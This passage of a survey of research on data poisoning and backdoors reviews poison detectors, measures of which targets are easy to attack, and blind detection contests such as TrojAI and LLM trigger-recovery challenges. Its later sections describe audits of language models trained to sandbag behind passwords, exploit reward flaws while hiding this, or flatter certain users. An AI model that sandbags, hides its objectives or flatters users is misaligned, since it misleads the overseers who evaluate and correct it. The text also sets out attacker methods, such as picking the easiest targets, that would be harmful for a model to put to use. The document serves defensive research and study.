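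BAIT assumes that the attacker wants the model to output a fixed text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may produce different code for each prompt, and the 2026 scanner for code models looks for vulnerabilities instead of a fixed text. BAIT does not search for triggers, but an unusual trigger can still defeat it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the backdoor responds to prompt length, and BAIT found either nothing meaningful or an unrelated text in the infected models. It raised no false alarms on the clean models.

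### The defender's second move

A defender who has the training data can look for the poison itself. Many methods first train a model in the usual way, then check whether the poisoned examples form a separate group in its internal representations. These methods fail when there are few poisoned examples or when the attacker has designed them to blend in. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that this approach wastes the defender's "home field" advantage, the freedom to alter the data and the training once the attacker can no longer change the poison. PDB relies on the same advantage.

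Confusion training exposes poisoned images by poisoning the data a second time. The defender gives random labels to a small set of clean images, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and trains a model on these and the received data together, with much more weight on the random labels. This destroys the link between what each class looks like and its label. If the attacker has added a white square to some images and labeled them "frog", the link between the square and "frog" survives, because the clean images contain no white squares. The trained model gets most ordinary images wrong, so the defender removes any received image whose given label the model still predicts.

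The defender does not need to know the attacked class or the false label, because the random labels disrupt all classes at once. The attacker may know the method in advance, but cannot tailor the poison to the random labels, because the defender draws them after receiving the poison.

Confusion training has a mixed record in later tests. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, it found nearly all the poison in most attacks on CIFAR-10, but none in two of the twelve. They were testing a rival method, SCR, and gave each detector that needs clean images 30 per class. For CIFAR-10 that makes 300, near the lower end of the range Qi and colleagues had used.

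### Subtracting what clean images can explain

SCR starts from an ordinary model trained on the suspect data. It approximates the model's internal representation of each training image as a mixture of the representations of clean images with the same label. For a frog photographed from above, the mixture might draw on several clean frogs in similar poses. SCR then subtracts the mixture and looks for a remainder that many images with the same label share, as they would if all of them contained a white square. A large remainder in a single image is weak evidence of poisoning, because an unusual frog may leave one too.

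It next compares the strength of this shared remainder across classes. Only if a class stands out does SCR remove images from it.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference images, at 30 per class | 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Number of attacks | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Poison found by confusion training | 80.3% | 62.0% | 87.0% |
| Poison found by SCR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
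| Clean images discarded by SCR | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

One of the attacks, TaCT, uses a trigger that works only on inputs from a chosen class. SCR found at least 99.8% of TaCT's poison on each dataset. Retraining on the remaining data gave an average attack success rate below 1%. On the three datasets without poison, SCR flagged no class and discarded no data.

The percentages in the last row are low, but the loss was concentrated. If all the discarded images came from the flagged class, that class lost about a fifth of its clean images on CIFAR-10 and nearly half on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy on the class was still only two to four percentage points lower than after a perfect removal of the poison, and close to that of a model trained on clean data.

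Yang and colleagues also removed the comparison between classes, so that SCR filtered every class. This version found at least as much poison but discarded 47% to 63% of the clean images. SCR fits the suspicious direction to each class's own images, so in a clean class it picks up a harmless feature that many of them share. Comparing the classes prevents this, but the comparison relies on SCR's assumption that there is a single false label. An attack that gives each class a different false label could leave a shared remainder in every class, so none would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several false labels to future work.

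### What two confirmed examples are worth

SCR and confusion training both look for something that many poisoned images share. Poison without a trigger, like the altered frogs of Shafahi and colleagues, needs a different approach. SAGE, by Han and colleagues, starts from examples that an expert has checked, which for CIFAR-10 are two clean images per class and two confirmed poisons. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, measures how similar each training image is to these 22, and SAGE removes an image if the confirmed poisons account for at least half of the total similarity.

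Against three attacks without a trigger, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded between 270 and 510 clean ones. The attack success rate fell to 5% or less. One competing method also reached 5% in one setting, but it removed about 20,000 images. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAGE found only half of the poisoned images, yet the success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

It did less well against four clean-label backdoors. Their success rates fell from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

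The two confirmed poisons show that an attack took place. Because these are clean-label attacks and both poisons are frogs, the defender also learns that the false label is "frog".

Finding two poisoned images may be hard. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who recognised every poisoned image would need to examine about 200 to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of such poison, and at that rate an inspector would need to examine at least 1,400. An attacker could also make the poisoned images less alike, so that two of them no longer lead to the rest, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

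### Clean examples of every class

None of these searches of the training data requires a guess about the target, but all of them need clean examples from every class. When Han and colleagues compared clean sets that represent all classes equally with sets drawn at random, SAGE discarded about 200 clean images with the balanced sets and between 1,500 and 2,200 with the random ones. For SCR, the number of reference images grows in proportion to the number of classes, as the number of protective samples did, and detection gets worse with very few images per class.

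The examples also have to be clean. If a defender draws 100 images from a training set with 1% poison, the chance that at least one is poisoned is again 63%. One detector that Han and colleagues discuss performed worse than random selection when a single poisoned image was among its 100 supposedly clean references. The defender can avoid this by taking new photographs, but then needs photographs of every class.

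In continual learning, the defender needs clean examples of each new class by the time the task that introduces it arrives. The defender's advantage of acting after the attacker lasts only until the attacker prepares the next batch of poison.

Comparing classes also becomes difficult when a task contains only two. SCR measures how far a class's score lies from the median of all classes, in units of the median distance from that median. With two classes, the median is halfway between them, so each lies one unit away, however strong the attack. SCR's threshold is ten units, so it could never flag either class. A defender could keep the scores of earlier classes for comparison, but this would not help in the domain-incremental setting, where Umer and Polikar attacked Split CIFAR-10, because the model only ever has two labels.

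## Measurements of which targets are easy to attack

A defender who cannot guard every target equally could start with the easiest ones to attack, if targets differ enough in difficulty and the defender can tell which are easier. Several papers have measured these differences, and some predict a target's difficulty without running an attack.

### 900 attacks on airplanes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked each of the first 100 airplanes in CIFAR-10's test set nine times, once for each false label. Their attack, gradient matching, uses no trigger and leaves the training labels alone. It makes changes invisible to people in the training images, so that training on them pushes the model in the same direction as training on the airplane with the false label would. The attacker could alter 500 images, 1% of the training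 set, and knew the training data, the type of network and the training procedure.

The researchers ran each attack eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded at most three times.

### Predictions from clean training

Xu and colleagues propose four measures of difficulty. The first, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is based on the assumption that an image is easy to attack if it is hard to classify. They trained 100 models on clean data, each from a different random starting point, and recorded each model's prediction for the image after each of 40 passes through the data. An image's EPA is the share of these 4,000 predictions that were correct.

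In each of the ten classes, they then attacked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. For airplanes, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the high-EPA images and 94% of the time on the low-EPA ones.

Some of these attacks would have succeeded without poison, because the clean model already gave the false label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and false label across all classes. This probably explains little of the gap. If a quarter of the attacks on low-EPA airplanes had succeeded for this reason, the success rate for the rest would still be about 92%. Another experiment used only images that all the clean models classified correctly at the end of training, and retrained only a network's last layer. The attack by Shafahi and colleagues succeeded on 1% of the high-EPA images and 28% of the low-EPA ones. A stronger attack, bullseye polytope, succeeded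 on 50% of the high-EPA images and 95% of the low-EPA ones.

EPA predicts attack success much less well for ordinary images. The comparison used only the top and bottom 5% of CIFAR-10's 1,000 test airplanes. For 200 airplanes chosen at random, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was −0.14, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.51, and EPA accounted for about 26% of the variation.

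The difference between easy and hard images is clearer when the attacker has less poison, as this test on dogs shows.

| Poisoned images | 500 | 250 | 125 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, high EPA | 96% | 74% | 59% | 26% |
| Attack success, low EPA | 99% | 96% | 95% | 66% |

High-EPA images took far more poison than low-EPA images to attack with about the same success rate. In a further test with ten images of each kind, 2,500 poisoned images gave a success rate of 73% on the high-EPA images, while 50 gave 70% on the low-EPA ones.

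On Tiny-ImageNet, high-EPA images were easier to attack than low-EPA ones, the reverse of what EPA predicts. With one false label, gradient matching succeeded against 66% of the high-EPA images and 25% of the low-EPA ones. With another, it succeeded against 78% and 53%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models learned too little from 500 training images per class. This is a serious limitation because a defender with 200 classes has a greater need to prioritize which targets to protect than one with ten.

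The second measure, the dominant prediction score (DPS), is the share of the 4,000 answers that went to the most common label, whether or not it was correct. On the 200 random airplanes, DPS did somewhat worse than EPA, with correlations of −0.10 and −0.39. If the models consistently make the same mistake on an image, its EPA is low but its DPS is misleadingly high, which makes the image look safe.

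### Distance and budget for a particular false label

EPA and DPS give each image one score, but the same image can be easy to pass off as a bird and hard to pass off as a truck. The other two measures depend on the false label. The poisoning distance, δ, is the smallest η above zero for which a model with the weights

w − ηg

gives the image the false label. Here w stands for the clean model's weights, and −g is the direction in which training on the image with the false label would move them. The defender changes the weights directly, so no poison is needed.

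The fourth measure, τ, estimates how much poison it would take to keep a model at the new weights w′. The clean data pull the weights away from w′, and the poison has to cancel that pull. A theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu gives the minimum budget as

τ = max(⟨w′, G⟩ / C, 0),

where G is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at w′, ⟨w′, G⟩ is its inner product with the weights, and C depends only on the number of classes. This is not a certificate for the image. Other weights may also produce the false label, and an attacker may be able to reach them with less poison.

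| Measure | What the defender needs besides the image | Computation on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | Clean training data, correct label | 100 training runs |
| DPS | Clean training data | 100 training runs |
| δ | Clean model, false label | 1.3 seconds for all nine labels |
| τ | Clean model, clean training data, false label | 30 seconds for all nine labels |

For each true class, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest false label to produce with the hardest. Average δ was smaller for the easier label in eight of the ten classes, and so was average τ. Horses were an exception for both. Individual values also varied a lot around the averages. For airplanes, δ averaged 0.119 for the hardest label and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030. Among images with similar EPA, δ and τ still separated easy targets from hard ones better than EPA did.

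All four measures require clean data or a model trained on it, and a defender who has either may not need the suspect data. Measuring models trained on suspect data could be misleading, because successful poison might make many of them predict the same false label and so raise the target's DPS. EPA also requires the test image's correct label, and a defender who knows that label doesn't need the model's prediction.

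### Counting the labels that would have to change

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* estimates, without needing a clean model, the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the test input the false label. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case, so the paper's tool calculates an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, it adds many copies of the test input with the false label to the training set, trains a classifier and counts the original examples that the classifier gets wrong. If the attacker changed those examples' labels, the classifier would fit the data perfectly.

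Changing two of about 1,400 labels was enough to allow a classifier that reads one handwritten 0 as a 4. In a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the upper limit on the number of label changes needed was around 3% of the labels for nearly 60% of test inputs. The lower limit was zero for most inputs but above 500 labels for 5% of them.

These numbers show what a classifier could do with the changed labels, but actual training may produce a different classifier. When the researchers changed the labels the tool had identified, the model gave the false label only 33% of the time on the census data and 17% on the digits.

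Knowing which labels could reverse a prediction may be more useful to a defender than knowing how many could. If two labels could reverse an important prediction, somebody can check those two. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) uses a similar list to challenge a model's decisions, and *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) looks for examples whose removal would reverse a prediction.

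### Why some groups are easier to attack than others

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced subpopulation attacks, which lower accuracy on one group of inputs while leaving the rest alone. The simplest version adds mislabeled examples from that group to the training data.

The experiments compared two ways of choosing the target group. One defines groups by features such as age and race, which suits an attacker with a particular group in mind. The other sorts the data into 100 clusters of similar examples, so that an attacker with no fixed aim can look for one that is vulnerable to attack. In both cases, the attacker added two poisoned examples for every member of the group.

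| Task | Average loss of accuracy, five weakest groups defined by features | Average loss of accuracy, five weakest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from photographs of faces | 19 points | 34 points |
| Income from census data | 20 points | 37 points |

Being able to choose the targets nearly doubled the damage. It also helped in a gradient-matching attack on 30 CIFAR-10 test images at once. The average success rate was 7% when Jagielski and colleagues picked the 30 images at random from one class and 13% when they picked them from one cluster. In the most successful of 24 attempts, the rate was 30% for the random images and 95% for the clustered ones.

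In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked 2,736 groups in census data to investigate why some are easier to attack than others. They measured how much poison it took to make a linear classifier get half of each group wrong. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted this amount well.

A better predictor was how much the attack would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the data. Rose and colleagues looked for the model that did best on the clean data while getting at least half of the group wrong, and compared its loss on the clean data with the ordinary model's. When the difference is small, the attacker can change the predictions for the group without changing many others, and such groups were easier to attack.

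A group's description is a poor substitute for this calculation. Two groups of female clerical workers were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. But attacking the group recorded as "not in family" took poison equal to 7% of the training set, compared with 2% for the group recorded as "unmarried".

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) did find a link between a group's size and how easy it is to attack. In their 1,626 poisoning experiments, the smallest groups were the hardest to attack. Among online comments, accuracy on the smallest groups fell by only four points on average, even when the attacker changed two thirds of their labels. This is compatible with Rose and colleagues' result, because they measured the total amount of poison needed, while Gupta and colleagues set the amount in proportion to the group's size, so small groups received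 few poisoned examples. The models also differed, since Gupta and colleagues mostly used neural networks.

The choice of model can affect an attack's success as much as the choice of group. For a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, the same attack lowered a very small language model's accuracy by 2 points and a larger model's by 82. A defender who replaces a small model with a larger one would therefore have to measure the groups again.

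### Differences between classes and tasks

Whole classes also differ in how easy they are to attack. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, attacks on cats succeeded 92% of the time even with the hardest false label, compared with 57% for airplanes. Cats are among the classes that clean models classify least accurately.

There is less evidence about which tasks are easy to attack in continual learning. Pawlak and colleagues found that poisoning the first task of Split CIFAR-10 did the most damage, but their attack lowers accuracy in general, so this does not show which task an attacker could target most easily. *PACOL* (2023) describes poison that makes a model forget one chosen task while the others may seem unaffected. Han and colleagues attacked the first and second tasks separately, but on Split MNIST, accuracy on the other tasks sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

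None of these experiments ranks tasks by the amount of poison needed to attack them. Any ranking might change as the model learns, because forgetting could make old classes easier to attack. The poisoning distance δ looks like the most practical measure because a defender could recalculate it after every task from the current weights and a few stored images, though nobody appears to have tried this.

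### When priorities help

The 900 attacks on airplane images can show how much prioritizing some targets would help against two kinds of attacker. Suppose the defender knows every success rate exactly and can fully protect chosen combinations of image and false label. The first attacker has a fixed target, which is equally likely to be any of the 900 combinations. The second wants to cause any error, so it attacks the unprotected combination with the highest success rate.

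| Combinations protected | Success of attacker with a fixed aim | Success of attacker free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 100% |
| 90 at random | 71% | 100% |
| The 90 easiest | 69% | 100% |
| The 528 easiest | 20% | At most 88% |
| The 743 easiest | Under 7% | At most 38% |

Setting priorities does not help the defender against the free attacker until all 528 combinations on which the attack always succeeds are protected. Someone who wants to sabotage self-driving cars may not care which road sign the cars misread, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that clustering would help such an attacker find the weakest signs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use their measures too, but note that attackers could already find easy targets by trying many attacks.

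An attacker with a fixed aim can't switch to another target. Someone who wants a face-recognition lock to accept one particular stranger gains nothing if it accepts a different one. Protecting the easiest targets first helps against such attackers, but in this example protecting the 90 combinations that are easiest to attack is only two percentage points better than protecting 90 at random, because most of the 900 are easy. The benefit is larger when there is less poison. In the test on dogs with 50 poisoned images, protecting a low-EPA image prevented two and a half times as many successful attacks as protecting a high-EPA one.

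The risk to a target depends on how likely attackers are to choose it, as well as on how hard it is to attack. If attackers are ten times as likely to target a high-EPA airplane as a low-EPA one, the defender should protect the high-EPA airplane first, even though attacks on it succeed half as often. The defender also has to consider how much harm each error would do, as in the earlier calculation of the best split between unequal targets.

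The 79% average understates the threat from an attacker who can choose the target. For an attacker with a fixed aim, it is too low for most combinations and far too high for the hardest ones. Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the hardest images, which they call the worst case. This is a good way to compare attacks, but these images are the worst case for the attacker. A defender facing an attacker who can choose any target needs to know the success rate on the easiest one that remains unprotected.

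## Blind tests in which defenders were not told the target

For most of the results so far, researchers chose the attacks themselves, so they knew what their defences had to find. In a blind test, one group plants the flaw and another has to find it.

### TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop software that detects backdoors in finished models. NIST ran the tests. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the organisers trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them.

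The first models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The organisers planted backdoors by adding a coloured polygon to some training images and changing their labels. A model could have up to four backdoors, each with its own true class and false label. Some triggers worked on only one class, and the organisers often trained the model to ignore them on others. Later models had triggers that worked only in a certain position or colour, or that tinted the whole image.

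Entrants received example models, labelled as clean or backdoored, and used them to build a detector. They sent the detector to NIST, which ran it without internet access on models it had withheld from them, so nobody could solve the task by inspecting those models by hand. For each model, the detector had to give the probability of a backdoor. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours. NIST did not tell entrants the attacked class, the false label or the trigger in the withheld models, but it did not require them to identify these either.

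The table shows the best AUC that three teams achieved with trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that sets off a backdoor. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Round | Models | Example models | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
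| March 2021 | Text sentiment classifiers | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 288 | 216 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

Scores mostly stayed above 0.9 even though the organisers tried to make the rounds harder and released fewer example models. Trigger inversion did especially well on larger models. Statistical analysis of a model's weights was faster but worked best on small models, and it needed examples for comparison.

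The perfect score on language models was partly due to how the organisers had built the backdoors. Each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and the models had learned both so thoroughly that they could often produce the rest from the first word. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever it saw "mercury". BAIT was well suited to these backdoors because it looks for a response that the model will complete from its first word.

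Weaker backdoors were harder to find. Backdoors in the April 2024 round had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors did not meet that threshold. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. But in a similar test on question-answering models, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05.

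Detectors also performed poorly on models from other rounds. One team's entries did well on the image classifiers of December 2020 but poorly on those of August 2020 and February 2021. All three rounds used the same kind of task, and all the attacks came from the organisers' list. A real attacker can choose an attack that is not on the list. NIST's *Results* page warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset tested and does not measure a detector's general quality.

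### Detecting a backdoor and naming the false label

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest held at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. It had separate tasks for detecting a backdoor, identifying its false label and locating its trigger. Seventy teams entered in total. At most 18 of them entered the detection task, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026).

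The networks classified handwritten digits, traffic signs or the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every backdoor was class-agnostic, causing inputs of any class to be given one false label. The organisers made the backdoors hard to detect by starting from clean networks and keeping the altered networks similar to the originals.

| Task | What entrants knew | Test networks | Best existing method | Winner |
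|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a backdoor | Half the networks have one | 1,000 | AUC 0.737 | AUC 0.9998 |
| Name the false label | All the networks have a backdoor | 1,000 | 55.7% correct | 98.6% correct |
| Locate the trigger | All have a backdoor set off by a patch | 1,000 | 6.6% overlap | 28.4% overlap |

Random guessing would have identified about 6% of the false labels. The winner of that task identified almost all of them, so telling the winner the labels would have made little difference. It would have helped someone using Neural Cleanse, the best existing method, much more, because that method got 44% of the labels wrong.

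Knowing that a model has a backdoor may make the target label easier to identify. *Cassandra* (2020) tested this on models from NIST's first two rounds. When its label predictor also received an estimate of the probability that the model had a backdoor, its accuracy rose from 72.5% to 94.7% in one round and from 70.0% to 88.1% in the other. Telling it whether the model actually had a backdoor raised accuracy further. The 98.6% in the 2022 contest may therefore be higher than the same method would achieve on a mixture of clean and backdoored models.

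None of these contests gave two groups the same models and told only one group the false label, so they don't directly measure how much not knowing the label reduces a defender's ability to decide whether a model is safe.

The winning detector calculated simple statistics for the weights in each layer and learned which values indicated a backdoor from 1,000 labelled example networks. These examples came from the organisers who made the test networks, and someone who downloads a single model from a stranger would not have a comparable set.

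In another part of the contest, entrants designed backdoors to evade three known detectors. The organisers used one of the best designs to make 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them backdoored. Neural Cleanse scored an AUC of only 0.603 on these, and two other standard detectors did no better than guessing. The two best entrants' detectors scored 1.00, so a new detector may still easily find a backdoor that evades published ones.

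### Language models with a known bad behaviour

In a 2023 contest, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one language model, told entrants the outputs these were meant to produce, and asked them to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the winning team's inputs produced the required output 98.7% of the time. But the team scored only 0.167 out of 1 for recovering the planted triggers, compared with 0.131 for the best baseline.

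Knowing the output made it easy to find some text that produced it, but that text was usually not what the attacker had planted. Finding an input that forces a bad output is therefore weak evidence that anyone planted a backdoor, which is a problem for a defender who doesn't know whether there is one.

For the competition described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) trained five versions of LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string followed the request. Each version had its own string. Entrants had access to the models and knew that all five had a backdoor and what it did. They also had a model that rated the safety of answers. A month before the deadline, the organisers told them that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

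Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The total safety score was 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best team's strings lowered it to −33.4, which is 91% of the drop the planted triggers caused. The runner-up's strings caused 84% of that drop. That team found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark at the end of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Five teams' strings caused less than a quarter of the drop, and one of those teams' strings made the answers slightly safer on average than with no trigger.

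The two best teams succeeded by comparing the five models. All five came from the same original model, so the tokens in a model's trigger tended to have changed more in that model than in the other four. For four of the models, the winning team used this to cut the list of possible tokens from 32,001 to 62 or fewer. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models. The third-placed team searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely, without using this comparison, and got 65% of the way.

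The backdoors were also unusually strong, because the organisers had poisoned a quarter of the safety-training data. Even so, the winning string for one model shared no token with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers than the trigger did.

### Audits for an unknown behaviour

In a 2025 audit, Marks and colleagues asked teams to find out what was wrong with a language model without telling them what it was. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

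*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models designed to look suspicious, which the audit did not. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. They could question the models and examine their internal activity, but were not allowed to train them at first. They also had a weaker model they knew was harmless.

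After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, one fewer than if they had called every model harmless.

Reading the models' answers was not enough, because the first team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests but also raised false alarms. The auditors' success depended heavily on how hard the first team tried to fool them. In an earlier trial, when that team had made little effort to hide the sandbagging, the auditors' methods mostly worked within 40 person-hours.

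Human audits are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 language models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways and trained the models not to confess. The behaviours included flattery, subtly favouring Russia's interests and inventing citations about AI safety.

The agent knew that there was a planted behaviour but not what it was. It could write 25,000 tokens while investigating and then make ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough to succeed. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied document openings and collected the audited model's continuations. Tools for examining the model's internal activity helped on some models,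 but none did as well overall.

The agent's success depended strongly on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some behaviours appeared only for certain users, much as a class-specific backdoor works only on certain inputs. One model, for example, gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model tended to invent users who worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

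Guessing in advance where to look had mixed effects. Petri, an automated auditor, tests a model with a set of prepared scenarios, many of them about sabotage. With Petri's results, the agent found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 without them. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 30.9%. The agent often followed up Petri's results instead of exploring for itself.

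An audit can also fail because the model barely shows the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that their 56 models showed the planted behaviours more strongly than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test, fixed in advance, to 13 smaller models from the same collection, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unaltered model.

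### When most models are clean

Most of these tests are guaranteed to include some flawed models, and often half or all of the models are flawed. This makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use, where false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier example of the detector HTell.

An auditor who has to name a flaw can't conclude that there is none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) avoids this by telling an AI auditor that the model *may* have a hidden behaviour and letting the auditor answer that there is none. But the instructions also tell the auditor to commit to the most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak, which could still encourage false alarms.

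### Removing what the auditors find

TrojAI also held contests in removing backdoors, and success varied widely by type of model. On image classifiers, one team reduced the attack success rate to 7% with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. On language models, the entry with the best overall score left the backdoors working 66% of the time, compared with 76% for an entry named after NIST's example program. The final report describes complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

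In the sandbagging audit, removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model on that test. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging without needing to know which models are affected. They caution that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than ones that sandbag for other reasons.

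However, the correct answer had to come from the affected test, since training on other tests did not work. A defender who doesn't know which tests a model is sandbagging therefore needs at least one correct answer for every test.
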